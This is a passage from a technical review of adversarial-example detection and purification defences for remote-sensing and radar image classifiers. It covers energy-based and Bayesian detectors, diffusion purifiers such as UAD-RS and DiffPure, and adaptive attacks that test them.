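Here p(x) is the probability the model assigns to the image and Z is a constant, so high energy means an improbable image. Zhang, Gao and colleagues argue that adversarial examples should be improbable because they look like one class and get the label of another. But ordinary training doesn't make the energy reflect how likely an image is, because adding the same number to every class score changes the energy but not the training loss.

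They therefore also fine-tune the classifier to separate the two groups, using the loss

L = L_CE + λ · [max(0, E(x_clean) − E_LB) + max(0, E_UB − E(x_adv))]

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, and λ, set to 0.1, weights the energy terms. E_LB and E_UB are the average energies of clean and attacked images in a small validation set. If these averages are −12 and −7, a clean image with an energy of −10 adds a penalty of 2 before weighting, and so does an attacked image with an energy of −9. A clean image with an energy of −13 adds no penalty.

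Some of the attacks could change the whole image, while others could change only the pixels showing the vehicle, which would probably be easier to do in a real scene. The table gives the percentage of successful Carlini-Wagner attacks that each detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Network | Area attacked | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
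| DenseNet121 | Whole image | 61.1 | 48.4 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| DenseNet121 | Vehicle only | 33.5 | 48.4 | 77.2 | 91.7 |
| ResNet34 | Whole image | 40.7 | 18.9 | 72.7 | 85.9 |
| ResNet34 | Vehicle only | 16.3 | 43.6 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| VGG16 | Whole image | 10.3 | 49.5 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG16 | Vehicle only | 12.0 | 19.1 | 17.0 | 53.4 |

Without fine-tuning, energy detected fewer than half of the attacked images in every row and was sometimes worse than confidence. Fine-tuning raised the detection rate by at least 34 points in every row. On each network, the fine-tuned detector outperformed the Mahalanobis distance by more when the attack was confined to the vehicle. However, the team seems to have fine-tuned the detector on the same kind of attack they tested it on, since they left out attacks that produced too few images for fine-tuning.

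Zhang, Gao and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, while Chen and colleagues and Ye and colleagues do not report one. They changed FGSM and BIM to maximise L(x, y) − 0.1 · E(x), aiming to raise the classifier's loss and lower the energy together. The share of images that fooled DenseNet121 under BIM fell from 100% to 3.76%, and no network was fooled more than 8.66% of the time. They conclude that the detector has a "preliminary ability to resist adaptive attacks".

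The algebra suggests a different explanation. The classification loss equals −f_y − E, where f_y is the score of the true class, so the attack was maximising

−f_y(x) − 1.1 · E(x)

If p_y is the probability of the true class, this objective changes with f_y at a rate of 1.1p_y − 1. The rate is positive when p_y is above 91%, as it is for most clean images that a good classifier recognises. At 99%, the rate is +0.089 for the true class and only +0.011 for all the wrong classes combined, so the attack begins by making the classifier more certain of the correct answer.

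Tramèr and colleagues found the same mistake in other adaptive attacks, which used a loss that can keep rising without the model making an error. The mistake would also explain why the one-step and iterative versions had nearly the same success rates on each network. We can learn little about the detector from the low rates, which are evidence of a badly chosen objective.

A better attack would first change the label and then lower the energy, as Carlini and Wagner did against a detector that measured how typical an image's features were. Once a wrong class has the highest score, lowering the energy mostly means raising that score further, so the two aims no longer conflict. Fine-tuning might still make the attack harder, but the published test can't show whether it does.

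### Disagreement between networks

The radar detector of Ye and colleagues is a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one fixed value. To classify an image, the detector draws T sets of weights, runs the network with each, and averages the resulting probabilities. If those probabilities vary widely across the sets, the image is probably unlike the training data.

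The score is the mutual information between the label and the weights:

I ≈ H((1/T) Σᵢ pᵢ) − (1/T) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the list of class probabilities from the i-th network, and H is entropy, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions.

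Suppose one network assigns a 99% probability to a vehicle being a tank, and another assigns a 99% probability to it being a truck. Their average prediction is evenly split, with an entropy of 0.69, while each network's own entropy is only 0.06. The score is the difference, about 0.64. If both networks had given even odds, the score would be zero because their predictions would match, even though the image was ambiguous.

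The attack added one to three artificial radar reflectors to each vehicle. With three, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 97% to between 8% and 17%. Ye and colleagues tested three network designs against each number of reflectors, using 500 clean and 500 attacked images each time. The system can also highlight the pixels that most influenced the decision, so an analyst knows where to look.

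Ye and colleagues set the threshold using 50 clean images and 50 attacked ones. In a sample that small, a 10% false-alarm rate is five clean images, and one more or fewer changes the rate by two percentage points. An operator who needed a rate of one in a thousand would need far more clean images to set the threshold.

The reflector attack targets the classifier, and Ye and colleagues do not report an attack on the uncertainty score. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the randomised classifier shows how such an attack might work. The attacker looks for a change that makes all the sampled networks predict the same wrong label, so their disagreement falls close to zero.

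Bayesian networks have since done badly in tests on small everyday images. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) trained them in four ways, including variational inference, the general approach that Ye and colleagues used. Simple PGD attacks broke all four. Detection failed even against attacks designed only to change the label, not the uncertainty score. Feng and colleagues also re-examined earlier claims that Bayesian networks are robust, including those in the 2018 study by Smith and Gal that had inspired the radar detector, and attributed the apparent robustness to implementation errors.

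These results don't carry over directly to Ye and colleagues' detector. PGD can change every pixel, whereas someone placing three reflectors on a vehicle has far fewer choices and may not find an arrangement on which all the networks agree. But an attacker who can edit the image file doesn't have this restriction. Feng and colleagues also found that attacks could make the networks reject ordinary images. An attacker could use this to flood analysts with false alarms and hide the few images that matter.

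### Attacks the detector hasn't seen

A designer can train a second network to recognise attacked images instead of measuring how the classifier behaves. This normally takes many adversarial examples, but Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2023) need only a few in *Detecting High-Resolution Adversarial Images with Few-Shot Deep Learning*. They measure the distribution of noise in those few real examples and generate artificial noise with the same distribution. Because the noise is new in each round of training, the detector can't memorise it. The detector also uses the errors that JPEG compression introduces.

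The new detector classified images as clean or attacked with an accuracy of 98.65% for FGSM, 96.69% for BIM, 96.17% for DeepFool and 91.08% for Carlini-Wagner. An existing detector was more accurate against all four attacks, with 95.02% for Carlini-Wagner, so the new detector's main advantage is that it needs fewer real examples.

Zhao and colleagues tested detectors on attacks stronger or weaker than those used in training. A detector trained on FGSM noise of strength 2, or about two brightness levels, caught 99.86% of images attacked at strength 8, but one trained at strength 8 caught only 3.23% of images attacked at strength 2. The second detector's overall accuracy was still 51.14%, because it correctly passed nearly all the clean images. Designers should therefore train detectors on faint attacks, though even that may not help against a different kind of attack. The experiments vary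 the method and strength of the attack but don't include an attack that tries to fool the detector.

The broadest recent comparison is *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (2026), by Zaveri and Maiya from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation. They tested how well 20 network designs could identify authentic images and three kinds of manipulation: AI-generated changes to the scene, small pixel-level perturbations, and adversarial patches. The networks included conventional designs, models pretrained on Earth-observation images, and vision-language models, which process both images and text.

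Generated changes and patches were usually easier to recognise when the test images resembled the training images. The networks most often confused authentic images with those containing subtle pixel-level perturbations, which most of the detectors above are meant to catch. They also had trouble with images from outside datasets and with unfamiliar variants of each manipulation, which are an easier test than adaptive attacks. Zaveri and Maiya warn that a strong benchmark score doesn't guarantee reliable screening in practice.

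### Is detection any easier than classification?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that detecting attacked images is much easier than classifying them correctly. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly labels the clean image, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. One can then build a classifier that never rejects anything and resists every change up to ε/2.

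The classifier takes an image that an attacker has altered by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the clean original is one such image. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label, so the label must be right.

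The search would take far too long to run in practice, but researchers can use the argument to check whether a claim is plausible. A CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, but the best one known at the time, without extra training data, had about 79%. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. This doesn't prove that the 12 results were wrong, but other researchers had already broken many of those detectors completely.

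The check is less informative for MSTAR, where robust classification seems to be easier. The fine-tuned energy detector caught 98.9% of successful FGSM attacks on DenseNet121 at 8/255. If it did as well against every attack, that would imply that a classifier exists with robust accuracy of roughly 90% at 4/255. This figure is not absurd, because Wickramasinghe and colleagues' best radar network kept 83.79% under PGD at twice that budget. Only a test with a stronger attack can show whether the detector is that robust.

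Conversely, a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2 can serve as a detector for changes up to ε. Randomised smoothing provides a practical version, in which the system rejects every image whose certified radius is below some minimum R. If it accepts both a clean image and an altered version no more than 2R away, both certificates cover the midpoint, which is within R of each image, so the two images must have the same label. With the radius of 0.58 from the earlier example, this protects against wrong labels up to a distance of 1.16, apart from the small chance of error in each certificate. That is twice the distance smoothing guarantees by itself, but still far short of the 13.9 that an ordinary 8/255 attack can cover.

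## How does purification clean an attacked image?

When a detector flags an image as attacked, the system still has no label for it. Adversarial purification tries to supply one by repairing every incoming image before classification. The defence works if the classifier gives the repaired version of an attacked image the same label as the clean original.

The main advantage of purification is that it doesn't require retraining the classifier. An agency can protect a model that it bought and can't modify, or put one purifier in front of several models that use the same imagery. By contrast, *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that adversarial training needs another round of training whenever a new kind of attack appears. However, the purifier adds computation for every image. It also alters clean images, which may lose detail that the classifier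 needs.

### Purifiers that learn from attacked images

The most direct approach is to train a network on pairs of attacked and clean images. Xu, Yu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Task-Guided Denoising Network for Adversarial Defense of Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, made the attacked images with five steps of I-FGSM. An ordinary denoiser learns only to match the pixels of the clean image. Theirs also had to match what a fixed ResNet-18 classifier made of it:

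L = |T(x′) − x| + λ · ‖Φ(T(x′)) − Φ(x)‖ + ‖p(T(x′)) − p(x)‖

Here T is the denoiser, x′ is the attacked image and x is the clean one. Φ is the classifier's internal features, p is its class probabilities, and λ is 0.001. The extra terms matter because two images can look the same to a person and still get different labels. On attacked UCM images, the VGG16 network scored 68.67% after the task-guided denoiser and 49.81% after CBDNet, a conventional denoiser, although people could hardly tell their outputs apart.

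The test images came from Mixcut-Attack, which the denoiser had not been trained on. After denoising, 15 of the 16 classifiers scored between 59% and 79% on UCM, but ResNet-18 rose only from 2.95% to 9.90%. Xu and Ghamisi had used ResNet-18 as the substitute in their transfer experiments, and its near-zero starting score suggests that they made these images on it too. If so, the denoiser protected classifiers against transferred images but failed to protect the one whose weights the attacker had used.

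*Perturbation-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) combines purification with adversarial training in a method called PSGAN. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that produces samples and a second network that is trained to tell them from real ones. In PSGAN, the generator produces perturbations instead of clean images. The system multiplies the perturbation by a factor called the seeking radius and subtracts the result from the attacked image to produce a reconstructed image. The classifier is then trained on clean, attacked and reconstructed images, so PSGAN loses the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged. The reconstructions are imperfect, and they stand in for attacks that do not exist yet.

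### Searching for a cleaner image

A purifier trained on attacked images may learn the noise of those particular attacks. In *Adversarial Defense Method Based on Latent Representation Guidance*, Da, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train their purifier, a variational autoencoder, on clean images only. It compresses an image into a short description, called the latent representation, and rebuilds the image from it. Each incoming image goes through the following loop.

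1. The autoencoder compresses the image and rebuilds it.
2. A conventional filter removes the finest patterns from the incoming image, which gives a smoothed reference.
3. The system measures how much information the rebuilt image shares with the reference and keeps the best reconstruction so far.
4. It adjusts the latent representation to bring the kept image closer to the reference, and rebuilds again.

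The loop runs 200 times per image. The table gives the percentage accuracy that Da and colleagues reported on UCM. PGD and AutoAttack could change each pixel by at most 0.01 of the brightness range, about a third of the usual limit of 8/255.

| Classifier | Purifier | Clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | 77.86 | 10.71 | 0.00 | 3.81 |
| AlexNet | Yes | 76.19 | 42.38 | 72.14 | 46.19 |
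| ResNet-18 | No | 85.95 | 19.76 | 0.00 | 16.67 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 83.33 | 26.67 | 57.38 | 31.19 |

Like random resizing, the purifier worked best against Carlini-Wagner, which changes an image only as much as necessary to fool the model. Against PGD it added only seven points for ResNet-18. Purification would break even on AlexNet if PGD attacks made up 5% of images, but on ResNet-18 only at about 27%, according to the formula used earlier for adversarial training.

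Purifiers can also reduce accuracy when an image has an ordinary defect. Da and colleagues tested theirs on CIFAR-10 photographs with impulse noise, where scattered pixels take extreme values, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 50.10% to 27.45%. They consider this normal for such defences, but real sensors also produce faulty pixels.

### Drowning the perturbation in noise

Most recent purifiers use diffusion models. The best documented one for overhead images is UAD-RS, a four-step method that Yu and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024.

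1. Train a diffusion model on clean images from the dataset. Each training step adds a known amount of Gaussian noise to an image, and the network learns to predict that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. Training uses no labels and no attacked images.
2. Add noise to the incoming image, equal to T steps of the model's noise schedule.
3. Run the denoising network T times, so that it removes a little of the noise each time.
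4. Give the result to the classifier.

The formula for the second step is

x_T = √ᾱ_T · x′ + √(1 − ᾱ_T) · ε

where x′ is the attacked image and ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The schedule assigns each step t a small noise variance β_t, and ᾱ_T is the product of (1 − β_t) over the first T steps. As T grows, ᾱ_T shrinks, so the image fades and the noise takes over.

In the standard linear schedule, β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, and pixel values run from −1 to 1. At step 100, ᾱ is about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. A perturbation of 8/255 of the brightness range is 0.063 on this scale, so the noise is about five times as large. The table gives the same calculation for other steps, with the noise converted to brightness levels out of 255.

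| Steps of noise | Image strength left | Noise, in brightness levels | Noise compared with an 8/255 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 5.5 | 0.7 times |
| 50 | 99% | 22 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 95% | 41 | 5.1 times |
| 120 | 93% | 48 | 6.0 times |
| 500 | 28% | 122 | 15 times |

The denoiser then has to remove the perturbation along with the noise. A simplified calculation shows how. Take one component of the image, such as the contrast between two neighbouring pixels, and suppose that across clean images it varies around its average along a bell curve with standard deviation s. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the best possible denoiser keeps only this share of any departure from the average:

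s² / (s² + σ²)

Fine contrasts vary little in smooth terrain, so their standard deviation, s, might be 4 brightness levels. The denoiser keeps about 1% of these contrasts at step 100, where the noise level σ is 41, and 35% at step 10, where σ is 5.5. A broad shape such as a runway covers many pixels, so its signal adds up. Its s might be 200, and the denoiser then keeps 96% of it at step 100.

The calculation also shows that the denoiser removes faint, fine patterns whether they came from an attacker or from the ground, so crop rows and roof tiles disappear along with the perturbation. A perturbation made of broad, natural-looking shapes would mostly survive. A real diffusion model is more flexible than this formula and generates plausible new detail to replace what it removed. The new detail depends on the random noise, so two runs on the same image give slightly different results.

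### How much noise to add

Yu and colleagues show on a single attacked image that adding noise for a few steps preserves most of the texture but leaves some of the perturbation, while adding it for many steps removes the perturbation and much of the scene's content. *TARO* (2026) still describes an "intrinsic robustness–fidelity tension" in diffusion purifiers, and combines denoised versions from several noise levels instead of choosing one.

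*Divide and Conquer* (2025) criticises adding equal noise everywhere because this damages pixels that needed no cleaning. It instead adds strong noise only to the pixels the classifier relies on most and weak noise to the rest. Neither method has an obvious counterpart in remote sensing yet.

UAD-RS chooses one noise level by comparing statistics. It takes 100 attacked images, purifies them at each of several levels between 10 and 120 steps, and passes the results through the classifier to extract their features. It then calculates the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between those features and the features of clean images. In its standard form, this is

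FID = ‖μ_p − μ_c‖² + tr(Σ_p + Σ_c − 2(Σ_p Σ_c)^½)

where μ is the average of the features, Σ is their covariance (how they vary together), p stands for purified and c for clean. The symbol tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Suppose a feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on clean images. After 10 steps of noise and denoising, the attacked images have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 3. The distance, which is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations, is 4 + 1 = 5. After 60 steps the values are 4.5 and 1.8, and the distance is 0.29. After 120 steps they are 4 and 1, and the distance is 2. The system would choose 60 steps, which gives the smallest distance, and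 use that level for the whole test set.

The procedure needs no labels, and Yu and colleagues describe the defence as working "without prior knowledge of adversarial perturbations". But the defender must already have 100 images that they know this attacker has altered. If 1 in every 1,000 images is attacked, collecting them would take 100,000 incoming images. The defender could instead make such images by attacking the classifier in-house, but the chosen level would then suit the defender's attack, which may be fainter or stronger than the real one.

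A hundred images is also a small sample for this statistic. ResNet-18's last feature layer has 512 values, and 100 images are too few to estimate how those values vary together. The system may still rank the noise levels correctly, which would be enough because it only has to find the one with the lowest score.

### Results on scenes

Yu and colleagues tested four classifiers against seven attacks. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on UCM in percent. All columns after the first show accuracy on attacked images after purification.

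| Classifier | Clean, no purifier | I-FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | Mixcut-Attack | Mixup-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.23 | 53.33 | 54.10 | 51.24 | 66.28 |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.19 | 68.57 | 68.19 | 40.48 | 39.05 |
| ResNet-18 | 96.38 | 66.48 | 66.86 | 54.19 | 48.95 |
| RegNetX-400MF | 95.04 | 75.81 | 75.81 | 72.57 | 62.19 |

Purification raised ResNet-18's accuracy under I-FGSM from zero to 66.48%, still 30 points below its accuracy on clean images. Mixcut and Mixup were the hardest attacks to clean up, although they should be the weakest because they use no knowledge of the target. After purification, they left accuracy lower than Carlini-Wagner did in 15 of 16 comparisons across UCM and AID. One explanation is that they push an image's early features towards a blend of real scenes, which a model of real scenes may not remove. They may also have had a larger perturbation budget,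 as Yu and colleagues do not state the budgets they used.

UAD-RS beat the older purifiers overall, though less clearly than its paper suggests. The paper describes PSGAN as marginally better in some cases, but in its own results on AID, PSGAN won 11 of the 28 comparisons. It won all four under FGSM and five of the seven for ResNet-18, by as much as 14 points. PSGAN did much worse against Mixcut and Mixup, where it left DenseNet-121 with about 18% accuracy, compared with about 32% for UAD-RS. This pattern fits PSGAN's design, because its classifier had trained on attacked images and did best against simple attacks.

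The comparison with the task-guided denoiser is harder to trust. Xu, Yu and Ghamisi, who also wrote the UAD-RS paper, originally reported that the denoiser scored 63.40% for AlexNet and 64.78% for RegNetX-400MF on Mixcut images from AID. When they reran it as a baseline for UAD-RS, it scored 22.88% and 35.24%. UAD-RS scored 47.98% and 59.42%, which is lower than the denoiser's original results. The two tests used separately trained classifiers, and the undefended scores differ, so the attacked images may not have been equally hard. But a gap of 40 points for AlexNet suggests that the denoiser was not working as it had before.

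Yu and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean images after purification, which is an important omission because nearly every image that passes through the purifier in practice would be clean. Da and colleagues found that purification lowered clean accuracy by less than three points on UCM. A diffusion purifier that adds noise several times larger than the perturbation could lower it more.

### Images the purifier hasn't seen

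Yu and colleagues also trained the diffusion model on UCM and used it to clean attacked images from AID. The table gives accuracy in percent under I-FGSM.

| Classifier | No purifier | Purifier trained on UCM | Purifier trained on AID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.00 | 35.76 | 57.12 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.02 | 43.42 | 59.36 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.00 | 37.40 | 56.44 |
| RegNetX-400MF | 0.02 | 50.68 | 67.72 |

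On AID images, a purifier trained only on UCM worked far better than no purification, but every classifier scored 16 to 21 points lower than with a purifier trained on AID. AID images come from many sources and range from 0.5 to 8 metres per pixel, while all UCM images are 0.3 metres per pixel. The UCM purifier was therefore never trained on images that show a whole airport in a few hundred pixels.

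*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) attributes the cleaning effect to diffusion models' tendency to produce images like those in their training data, which pulls an unfamiliar image towards the nearest familiar ones. Classifiers usually train on rotated, recoloured and blended images, which prepares them for variety, but designers of diffusion models avoid such changes because they want natural-looking output. Avoiding rotation makes less sense for overhead images, since a harbour can face in any direction.

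The same tendency may also affect the results on UCM itself. The code page for Yu, Xu and Ghamisi's *UAD-RS* (2024) gives a training command that reads from a folder called "UCM_FULL". If that folder holds the whole dataset, the diffusion model was trained on the clean originals of the test images and could restore them partly from memory. The 66.48% would then overstate performance on new images, even those from the same source. The folder's name is weak evidence, but anyone repeating the experiment should train the purifier without the test images.

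### Segmentation, speed and bright pixels

In segmentation, the purifier has to preserve the position of edges as well as the general look of the scene. Yu and colleagues tested it on Vaihingen, a set of aerial images with 9-centimetre pixels, and on Zurich Summer, a set of satellite images with 62-centimetre pixels. The table gives the percentage of pixels labelled correctly in clean images, in images altered by a Carlini-Wagner attack, and in the attacked images after purification.

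| Network | Vaihingen: clean | Attacked | Purified | Zurich: clean | Attacked | Purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 84.19 | 17.89 | 66.90 | 75.27 | 33.53 | 64.35 |
| PSPNet | 83.59 | 59.22 | 77.81 | 75.75 | 56.55 | 66.97 |
| FCN-8s | 82.61 | 17.93 | 58.16 | 73.99 | 36.45 | 62.59 |
| LinkNet | 83.19 | 28.86 | 75.81 | 73.54 | 44.94 | 63.78 |

With purification, PSPNet came within six points of its clean score on Vaihingen, while FCN-8s stayed 24 points below its own. The proportional loss was sometimes larger in F1 score, which balances missed pixels against false ones. FCN-8s on Vaihingen had an F1 of 64.63 on clean images and 37.03 after purification. On Zurich, two results were slightly worse with purification than with no defence. PSPNet fell from 54.88% to 53.12% under Mixup-Attack, and FCN-8s from 64.02% to 62.08% under Mixcut-Attack.

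The Zurich comparison with the task-guided denoiser is unusable in an early version of the paper. All the denoiser's scores there are identical to its scores on Vaihingen, which looks like a copying error. One of them, 80.85% for PSPNet under FGSM, is higher than PSPNet's accuracy on clean Zurich images.

Yu and colleagues list slowness as a limitation but give no timings. The method is slow because denoising from step 100 means running a large network 100 times per image. A scene of 1,500 tiles would need 150,000 runs, compared with 1,500 for the classifier alone. At 20 milliseconds each, the 150,000 runs would take 50 minutes. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* describes diffusion purifiers as impractical for real-time defence for this reason. Carlini and colleagues found that denoising in one step was both faster and more accurate for randomised smoothing, so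 a single-step version of UAD-RS would be worth trying.

The method also has trouble with very bright pixels. In overhead images, these can include metal roofs, greenhouses and snow.

### Cleaning features as well as pixels

The task-guided denoiser showed that an image can look clean and still mislead the classifier. Two newer designs from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an respond to this problem by going beyond the pixels and cleaning the features inside the network.

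*Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026), or DDAP, starts with a diffusion purifier whose two-stream denoising network filters the image by frequency. The purifier weakens the finest patterns, where perturbations tend to dominate, and is designed to keep the edges and shapes that identify the scene.

The second stage uses a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping bell curves, to learn the statistics of the classifier's early features on unattacked images. DDAP then scores how far each incoming image departs from that pattern. The further it departs, the more feature channels DDAP switches off, and it is more likely to switch off those that attacks disturb most.

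This second stage might help most against Mixcut and Mixup, because those attacks corrupt early features. DDAP's abstract reports consistent gains on UCM and AID with several networks and attacks, and a favourable balance between clean and robust accuracy, but it gives no figures.

The other design is non-local feature decoupling and soft-threshold masking (NDSM), from *Improving adversarial robustness in remote sensing scene classification via non-local feature decoupling* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). It splits the features midway through the network into robust and non-robust parts using non-local means, a denoising method that replaces each location with an average over similar locations anywhere in the image. Real structures such as rows of houses repeat across a scene, so averaging preserves them while removing most of the perturbation.

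The remainder still holds some useful information. NDSM calculates how strongly its locations relate to one another and applies a soft threshold τ to each of these values a:

soft(a) = sign(a) · max(|a| − τ, 0)

With a threshold of 0.2, a strong relation of 0.9 becomes 0.7, and a weak one of 0.15 becomes zero. NDSM adds what is left back to the robust part. Wu and colleagues report better protection than other defences on the UCM, AID and NWPU-RESISC45 scene datasets, against both known and unknown attacks, but the abstract gives no accuracy figures. What they call purification happens inside the network, so an operator probably couldn't add it to a finished classifier as easily as a filter placed in front.

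For radar, *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) uses a variational autoencoder to filter out content that doesn't help identify the vehicle. It reports over 90% accuracy on MSTAR against weak perturbations and over 60% against stronger ones. Purifiers also exist for damage other than fine noise, such as the artificial clouds in *Defense Against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object* (2024).

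### What the attackers had access to

Yu and colleagues call five of their seven attacks white-box, including I-FGSM and Carlini-Wagner. But the attacker computed each perturbation using the classifier and not the purifier, so these were grey-box tests of the defended system. In the other two attacks, Mixup and Mixcut, the attacker didn't have the classifier either. The original test of the task-guided denoiser used only Mixcut images.

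Da and colleagues came closest to an adaptive test by combining BPDA with expectation over transformation, but they ran it only on CIFAR-10 photographs, not on UCM. The purified classifier scored 72.68% under that attack and 57.31% under AutoAttack, both with a budget of 8/255. An attack designed to get past a purifier should do at least as much damage as a general-purpose one, so the higher score under the combined attack probably means it was poorly tuned.

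## Does purification survive an attacker who can see it?

A purifier P followed by a classifier f works like one longer network. An attacker who has both can look for a change δ to an image x that makes f(P(x + δ)) wrong, just as they would attack f alone. When P is a diffusion model, this takes a lot of computation. The first attacks on diffusion purifiers were weaker than they looked, which made the purifiers seem much more robust than they were.

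### Why the gradient is hard to compute

A diffusion purifier may run a denoising network with tens of layers a hundred times in a row. Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that the gradient must then pass back through thousands of layers. Each layer multiplies the gradient by some factor. If that factor averaged 0.99, the gradient would shrink to less than a trillionth of its size after 3,000 layers, and if it averaged 1.01, the gradient would grow trillions of times larger.

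Memory is another obstacle, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer, so memory use grows with the number of denoising steps. On the graphics card that Kang and colleagues used, the direct method couldn't handle 30 steps. The purifier also adds random noise, so the gradient changes from run to run. Averaging over 20 draws with expectation over transformation (EOT) requires running the whole chain 20 times for every step of the attack.

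None of this removes any adversarial examples. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a much simpler purifier, which applies JPEG compression 50 times. An attacker who computed gradients through all 50 rounds, with a budget of 8/255, left accuracy at 67.92%. An attacker who computed gradients through only one round, then tested the images against the same 50-round defence, cut accuracy to 7.10%. The other 49 rounds had made the gradients less useful to the attacker without protecting the classifier.

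### DiffPure and the attacks on it

The best-known diffusion purifier is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Like UAD-RS, it adds Gaussian noise to an image and then gradually removes it. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. The proof does not establish how close they are at the noise level DiffPure uses, so it does not provide a guarantee like that of randomised smoothing.

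The DiffPure paper tests its defence against adaptive attacks. It treats denoising as a continuous process and computes the gradient by solving a second equation, which saves memory by not storing intermediate results. The evaluation ran AutoAttack on 512 images, averaging 20 random draws per step. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored 70.64% under attack at 8/255 and 89.02% on clean images. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra data, scored 65.24% under attack.

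They also found that making the denoising steps deterministic raised clean accuracy slightly but reduced accuracy under attack from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness protects the classifier. Their attack may also have coped badly with randomness, and a later test supports this second explanation. *ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure using ordinary PGD, with gradients through the full chain and many random draws. Accuracy was 45.83% with random denoising steps and 41.21% with deterministic ones, a gap of less than five points, compared with 31 in the earlier test.

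DiffAttack reached a similar result in 2023. It runs the purifier forwards once and saves only the image after each step. It then works backwards, recomputing each step to get its gradient and discarding the intermediate results before moving on. Memory use stays almost constant even with 1,000 steps.

To deal with the vanishing gradient, DiffAttack adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_class + λ · E_t[α(t) · d(x_t, x′_t)]

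Here x_t is the image at noise level t while the purifier is adding noise, and x′_t is the image at the same level while it is removing noise. The distance between them is d, α(t) weights each noise level, and λ weights the whole term. Raising this distance makes the purifier rebuild the wrong image. Because the term applies to steps all along the chain, some of its gradients pass back through only a few steps.

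The attack also continues on images that the classifier has already got wrong once, because the purifier is random and the classifier may get them right next time. The table compares this attack's results with those of the earlier attack.

| Test images | Classifier | Budget | Accuracy, earlier attack | Accuracy, DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 70.64% | 46.88% |
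| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 4/255 | 82.81% | 71.88% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 40.93% | 28.13% |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 4/255 | 43.18% | 32.81% |

DiffPure had beaten adversarial training by five points on CIFAR-10 but was now 18 points behind. A gradient-free attack would not have revealed the problem, because Square Attack left DiffPure's accuracy at 82.81%. Boytsov and colleagues' random trio had similarly withstood both kinds of attack.

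### One run or the worst of ten

A random purifier may lead to the right label on one run and the wrong one on the next. If an image has probability q of being labelled correctly on each run, its chance of being labelled correctly on all N independent runs is qᴺ. An image with a 90% chance on one run has a 35% chance of being labelled correctly on all ten of ten runs.

Two purifiers with the same average score over single runs can therefore differ greatly against an attacker who retries. Suppose one always works on half of the attacked images and never on the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of working on any image in each run. Both score 50% on average. If the attacker can submit each image ten times and needs only one success, the first still scores 50% but the second scores about 0.1%.

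Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, scored several purifiers both ways. They used DiffHammer, a 2024 attack that looks for the random paths through a purifier on which it is most vulnerable, with its standard settings. They also tested their own purifier, FlowPure, which learns a direct route from attacked images to clean ones. During training, it sees points on the straight line between an attacked image x₀ and its clean original x₁:

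x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

The network v learns to output the direction of the line by minimising ‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖². If an attack raised a pixel from 100 to 108, the right output for that pixel is −8 everywhere on the line, and four quarter-steps of −2 restore the original value. This version adds no noise, but a second version, trained without attacked images, adds it at the start and between steps, much as DiffPure does.

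The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. "Worst of ten" counts an image as correct only if all ten runs gave the right label. The DiffHammer results come from samples of 512 images.

| Purifier | Clean, average | Clean, worst of ten | PGD, attacker unaware, average | DiffHammer, average | DiffHammer, worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.99 | 73.69 | 89.10 | 40.64 | 17.70 |
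| ADBM | 91.93 | 78.77 | 89.08 | 32.35 | 13.15 |
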